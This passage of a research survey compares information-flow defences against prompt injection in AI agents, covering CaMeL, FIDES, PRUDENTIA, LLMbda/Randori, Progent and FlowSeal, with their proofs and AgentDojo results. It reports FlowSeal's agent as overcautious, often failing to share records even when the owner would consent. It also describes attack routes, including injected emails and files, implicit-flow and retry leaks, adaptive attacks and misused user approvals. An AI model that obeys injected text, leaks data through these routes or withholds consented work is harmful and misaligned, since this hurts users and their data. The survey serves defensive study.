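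CaMeL is much less useful because its planner never sees the data its program retrieves. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, ran CaMeL's released code on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%), while SecureClaw completed 59. Wen's and Hu's groups had similar results for CaMeL. CaMeL's creators wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. These results support that claim for security but not for usefulness. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss of usefulness to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models should make fewer programming mistakes, but they still won't be able to plan around information that doesn't exist until the program runs.

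Kolluri and colleagues think comparisons like these are unfair to information-flow control. In practice, an agent without this defence usually asks the user to approve consequential actions. Benchmarks let that agent act without approval, but count an action blocked by the defence as a failure. They suggest measuring how many tasks an agent completes with a given number of human approvals. By that measure, even a basic planner with labels can need up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than one without, while completing as many tasks.

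The PRUDENTIA system adds to FIDES in two ways. It tells the planner about the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. It also lets the planner ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means treating it as trusted. For example, an email might list ten tasks that each need a consequential action. If the planner reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the planner can complete the tasks without asking again. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES with no human involvement, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions overall.

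Those figures come from runs without attacks and assume that the user approves whatever the task requires. They measure how often the agent has to ask, not how carefully people answer. Fewer questions should help, since people who face constant requests for approval tend to stop reading them, a problem the CaMeL paper also acknowledges. But a mistaken endorsement does more damage than a mistaken approval. A user who approves actions one at a time can notice a problem at each step, while a user who endorses an email containing an injected instruction gives the outsider's text the same standing as their own request. Endorsement is therefore safest for short texts that the user will read. Endorsing a summary is riskier, because the user would be vouching for text whose source they may never have seen.

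## What do the security proofs leave out?

The proofs behind these designs establish limits on which data can influence an agent's actions and which data can reach an outsider. Within their assumptions, they cover every injected instruction an outsider could write, whereas a benchmark covers only the instructions it contains. But they don't rule out a false summary or a payment to the wrong account. They also depend on people getting the labels and policies right.

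### Noninterference and why few agents satisfy it

A system satisfies noninterference if changing its secret inputs never changes what an outside observer sees. In the integrity version, changing the untrusted inputs never changes the trusted results.

Noninterference is too strict for most useful agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the times its user is free. The replies depend on a private calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it works as intended. Similarly, a privileged agent that acts on a summary of a stranger's email violates the integrity version, because its actions depend on untrusted text.

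Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference for FIDES because enforcing it would more or less stop an agent that had read anything secret from later using a tool with publicly visible effects. For confidentiality, they prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy. It covers secrets that the agent copies into a message or a file, but not what the agent's choices reveal. This two-line program shows the difference:

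```
if balance > 10000: alert_investment_team()
else: alert_debt_team()
```

Suppose a program alerts one team if a balance is above $10,000 and another team if it isn't. Neither alert contains the balance, but anyone who sees which team gets the alert learns whether the balance is above $10,000. This is an implicit flow, in which a secret affects what a program does rather than the data it sends.

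To define explicit secrecy, let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the agent's data that differ only in their secrets. Starting from d₁, the agent makes a sequence of tool calls, whose combined effect on the data is a function g. Explicit secrecy requires g(d₁) and g(d₂) to have the same public part. The definition applies the same calls to both versions, so it does not cover whether the agent would have made different calls starting from d₂.

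The program alerts the investment team when the balance is $20,000 and the debt team when it is $500. Repeating the call from the $20,000 run with a $500 balance still alerts the investment team, so the public result is the same and the program satisfies explicit secrecy. Noninterference requires rerunning the whole program with the $500 balance, and the program fails that test because the rerun alerts the debt team.

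Costa and colleagues defend explicit secrecy as a practical compromise that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy tracker for smartphones, also use. Explicit secrecy rules out the worst leaks, such as an agent emailing a whole document to an attacker. A single choice between two tools reveals only one bit, but an outsider who can cause many such choices could learn much more. The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. It doesn't cover what an observer could learn from timing or the size of network messages.

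### Declassification and endorsement

Because noninterference is so strict, most systems with information-flow control allow deliberate exceptions, as *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) explains. These include declassification, which releases secret data, and endorsement, which treats untrusted data as trusted.

Robust declassification limits the first kind of exception. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) describes it informally as the requirement that an attacker who interferes with a system can't learn more than one who only watches. Its example of a violation is a program that multiplies an untrusted number by a secret one and publishes the result. The attacker controls how much the program reveals, because supplying 0 reveals nothing and supplying 1 reveals the secret.

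FIDES provides a form of robust declassification when it allows consequential actions only in a trusted context. If the agent sends a confidential file under this policy, no untrusted text influenced the decision, so Costa and colleagues assume the release was intentional.

Endorsement deliberately lets untrusted data cross this boundary. Suppose a user endorses an email that lists the documents an auditor needs. The agent can then treat the list as trusted and send those documents, so the email's author has chosen what the agent releases. The system is working as designed, because endorsement is meant to let the email affect decisions that it otherwise couldn't. If an attacker wrote the email, the user made a mistake by endorsing it.

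Security proofs have to allow for endorsement, which means treating untrusted data as trusted. Earlier definitions of robust declassification banned it altogether. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) permits some endorsements, but its guarantee doesn't apply to programs that endorse and then declassify values an attacker may have influenced.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow* adds a rule called transparent endorsement, under which a system can endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could already read it. The rule would block endorsement of a summary that combines a stranger's email with the user's private notes, because the stranger couldn't read the notes. It wouldn't prevent a user from endorsing a malicious email on its own, since the stranger wrote it and could therefore read it.

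### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Dongol's alternative compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent. This definition doesn't need a list of permitted releases.

If an injected instruction makes the meeting assistant send the user's free times, the reply counts as secure because an ordinary meeting request would have got the same answer. The reply counts as a leak if the instruction makes the assistant include a password reset code, because no email could make the reference agent send one.

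Dongol proves that every plan is secure in this sense if the software permanently removes every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the agent's first untrusted read. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction causes only one tool call and that the model doesn't use secrets or the software's responses to decide when to obey. If the software removes the tools later, the agent can leak data in the meantime.

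The criterion covers only leaks, so it doesn't address an injected instruction that makes an agent delete files without revealing anything. It also doesn't cover systems with several agents. Dongol also points out that software could meet the criterion by blocking every tool call, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

### What LLMbda proves

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a form of noninterference for a much wider range of agents, including those that write and run their own code. The proof applies only to agents written in LLMbda, a small programming language the researchers designed for this purpose.

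In LLMbda, every value and every conversation with a model has a label. A conversation's label combines the labels of everything the program has sent it, and any code the model writes there runs under that label. A program can also open a separate, empty conversation, have the model read an untrusted email in it, and keep only the answer. Programmers can therefore write the dual LLM pattern themselves in LLMbda, whereas CaMeL and FIDES build it into the system.

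Models choose their words partly at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two starting points that differ only in data an observer isn't allowed to see. Let μ and ν give the probability of each result the observer might see from them, counting only runs that finish. Let div(μ) and div(ν) be the probabilities of not finishing, which include runs that a policy check stops. Then

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

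where Δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and ν. If the agent always finishes, the observer sees exactly the same probabilities in both cases. If it fails to finish 2% of the time in one case and 4% in the other, Δ is at most 0.03.

The proof uses an altered version of the program that skips any step whose label the observer can't see and puts an empty value in its place. The altered program never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities, ω, from both starting points. It also finishes at least as often as the original, which makes ω at least as large as μ and ν for every result. For each result, the difference between μ and ν is therefore at most (ω − μ) + (ω − ν). The probabilities in ω add up to at most 1, so, summed over all results, the first gap is at most div(μ) and the second is at most div(ν). Halving their sum gives the bound.

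By a second theorem, endorsing untrusted data can't cause a leak of data marked secret, however freely a program does it. Endorsement can still lead the agent to take a harmful action.

Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking system. The proofs describe the program that calls the model, which avoids the common weakness of proving something about a design and then running different code.

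### The criticism of CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found several places where its tracking fails. One is a version of a problem researchers described in the 1970s. CaMeL updates a variable's label only in the program branch that runs. If a private balance determines whether the program changes a variable, leaving the variable unchanged also reveals something about the balance, but the variable keeps its public label.

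Retries can also leak secrets. Whether CaMeL's policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, a leak that most systems of this kind tolerate. But ordinary Python code outside CaMeL's tracked interpreter restarts failed attempts, so an attacker could repeat the leak until they had the whole secret. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treats untrusted text as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer text. This directly affects hand-offs, because a program might well insert a summary into a sentence addressed to another agent.

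Costa and colleagues deliberately built two exceptions into FIDES. It ignores implicit flows of secrets, and its policies can allow an untrusted yes/no answer or choice from a list. Garby and colleagues consider both exceptions defensible but criticize them as hard to audit, because a reviewer looking at one run can't tell an intended exception from a real leak. Their introduction credits FIDES with a noninterference theorem, but they later describe its confidentiality guarantee as explicit secrecy, as the FIDES paper does.

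Both earlier papers had already conceded much of this. Costa and colleagues call the low-capacity exception an "escape hatch" and state that explicit secrecy leaves implicit flows open. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the CaMeL paper itself demonstrates two leaks and concludes that the system "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks". Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL also censors error messages to limit what retries can reveal, though without a formal guarantee, and that its creators called formal proof a "crucial direction" for future work.

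Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, handles retries by practising on made-up data until its program works, then running it on the real data. They tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. These are the results with MiMo-v2.5, one of three models:

| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Randori with endorsement | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |
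| CaMeL, policy checks off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

With so few tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for completion extend more than 20 percentage points either way. Randori's advantage over CaMeL with its checks on is clearer in the attacked runs, where Randori completed 59.5% of tasks and CaMeL completed 41.5%. Part of that advantage comes from a looser rule that lets Randori's planner endorse untrusted data by itself, before it has seen any, while CaMeL can ask the user.

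Across all three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both with GPT-5.2 and both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. With endorsement off, Randori blocked this attack, but it would also have had to refuse the genuine request.

In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a step that the agent's plan would never include. Writing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop those attacks, so they provide little evidence about the labels.

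### Four failures outside the proofs

Noninterference does not rule out a false but well-formed summary. It restricts what untrusted text can affect, but a summary labeled untrusted can depend on that text in any way. A false summary would indicate a flaw only if it were labeled trusted without endorsement.

Whether the proof covers a correct action with a bad argument depends on the policy. If the policy protects only the decision to make a payment, the proof doesn't rule out a payment to the wrong account. If the policy also requires a trusted account number, and an outsider can still change the number without anyone having endorsed it, the proof, the program or the labels contain an error. The two successful attacks on Randori did not result from such an error, because its planner had endorsed the file.

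The security proofs also don't cover **a person being misled by the text on their screen**. FIDES's standard checks apply to tool calls and treat replies to the user as harmless, though Costa and colleagues note that developers can add a check where that isn't appropriate. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks whose only result is misleading text.

The person might then approve a harmful action, which the software would accept as a trusted decision. In Dongol's examples, if the user approves "the next message", an injected instruction can use that approval to send private data instead. Approving the exact text prevents this. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data matches the approved text.

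An untrusted summary can end up labeled as trusted when one agent passes it to another, as in the three-agent CaMeL example. The receiving agent then starts from a false label, and no proof covers the two agents together, even if each has a valid proof of its own. CaMeL can also lose a label within a single system when it inserts untrusted text into a longer text, but that is a bug in its tracking.

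Narisetty and colleagues expect deployments to fail at these boundaries, where software has to determine which agent each part of a message came from. They found that none of the systems they surveyed specifies this properly.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can do well against a fixed set of attacks and still fail against an attacker who has studied it. Narisetty and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Those defences relied on training models or filtering text. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks actions outside the model, to see whether that kind of defence would do better.

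They ran it on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, using the first eight user tasks in each of three environments. Progent's checks are ordinary code, but a language model writes the policy and can update it while the agent works. The adaptive attack was designed to make that model permit the attacker's action. The table shows average attack success rates over three runs.

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
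|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up, but the test was weak. The agent ignored every injected instruction in the office tasks even without a defence, so those tasks can't be used to judge Progent. The adaptive attack also did worse overall than the standard one, probably because disguising the request made the agent less likely to obey. In banking, the adaptive attack did better by 1.8 points. Narisetty and colleagues put this change within one standard deviation, but it is larger than the standard deviation of either figure, though both rates are low.

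With the Progent defence on, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2% without it, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds similar defences, call the result a preliminary data point. They didn't test CaMeL or FIDES, or try an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as a payment to the wrong account. Such an attack would be the most relevant test of what the policy doesn't prevent.

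### Measuring how much leaks

Noninterference has only two verdicts, so an agent that reveals one bit fails just as an agent that reveals a whole medical history does. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, use three measures that distinguish between such cases. The item-level leak rate is the share of secret items that get out, and the run-level rate is the share of runs in which at least one does. Leak velocity also takes account of how early each item leaks. An item that first leaks in the agent's l-th monitored action scores

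1 / (1 + ln l)

and an item that never leaks scores 0. A leak in the first action therefore scores 1, one in the third scores about 0.48, and one in the tenth about 0.30. The velocity is the average over all items.

The researchers used these measures to test FlowSeal, their defence for agents that hold someone's private records. FlowSeal tracks which records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the recipient isn't authorised, a separate language model compares the text with the records to check whether it reveals anything. The attackers made ordinary requests without injected instructions. The researchers compared FlowSeal with a strict privacy prompt from an earlier project.

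| Type of request | Items leaked, prompt | Velocity, prompt | Items leaked, FlowSeal | Velocity, FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a shared page | 52.2% | 0.42 | 0.5% | 0.004 |
| Correct a list of records | 75.6% | 0.66 | 2.3% | 0.022 |
| Report through two channels | 43.8% | 0.42 | 2.2% | 0.021 |

The request to correct a list works much like an implicit flow. The attacker supplies a list of true and false entries about a patient, and the agent deletes the false ones. The agent never writes anything private, but the remaining entries show which facts are true. With two channels, the velocity under the prompt defence is almost as high as the share of items leaked, so most of those leaks happened in the agent's first monitored action.

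In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal leaked nothing, while another defence leaked 34.7% of items and at least one item in 48% of runs. The share of runs with a leak matters more when a single leaked diagnosis would be serious, and the share of items leaked matters more when the harm grows with each fact.

FlowSeal also has a theorem that private data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly classifies the text as safe. That exception matters because most of FlowSeal's usefulness depends on the checking model. When Shim and colleagues replaced the model with a rule that approved everything, leaks in the shared-page test rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. With a rule that blocked everything, leaks were only 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. The proved part of the system can't distinguish a harmless message from a leak without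 a model, and the theorem doesn't cover how often that model is wrong.

FlowSeal's agent leaked little, but it was also sometimes too cautious. When the records' owner was willing to consent to a legitimate request, the agent shared the records only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61.0–85.6% for the other defences tested. The agent often didn't ask for consent.

### What every guarantee assumes

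The security proofs don't establish that the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who is allowed to read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted. In one of FlowSeal's failures, the agent revealed a health detail that nobody had registered as private.

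The security proofs don't show that a system's policies are correct. LLMbda can guarantee that an agent obeys the checks in its tools, but a developer has to put a check on every tool that needs one. If the payment tool doesn't check the account number, an attacker can still get the money even though the theorem holds.

The planner reads tool descriptions before it does anything else, and Costa and colleagues treat them as trusted, along with the developer's instructions. An agent that installs tools from strangers may therefore have an outsider's text in its most trusted context. Dongol and Shim and colleagues exclude malicious tool descriptions from their guarantees.

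The proofs assume that the user's request can be trusted. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that a user can be tricked into pasting untrusted text into a request, so that the text is labeled as trusted from the start. Microsoft found web buttons that had the same effect, adding untrusted text to the request with one click.
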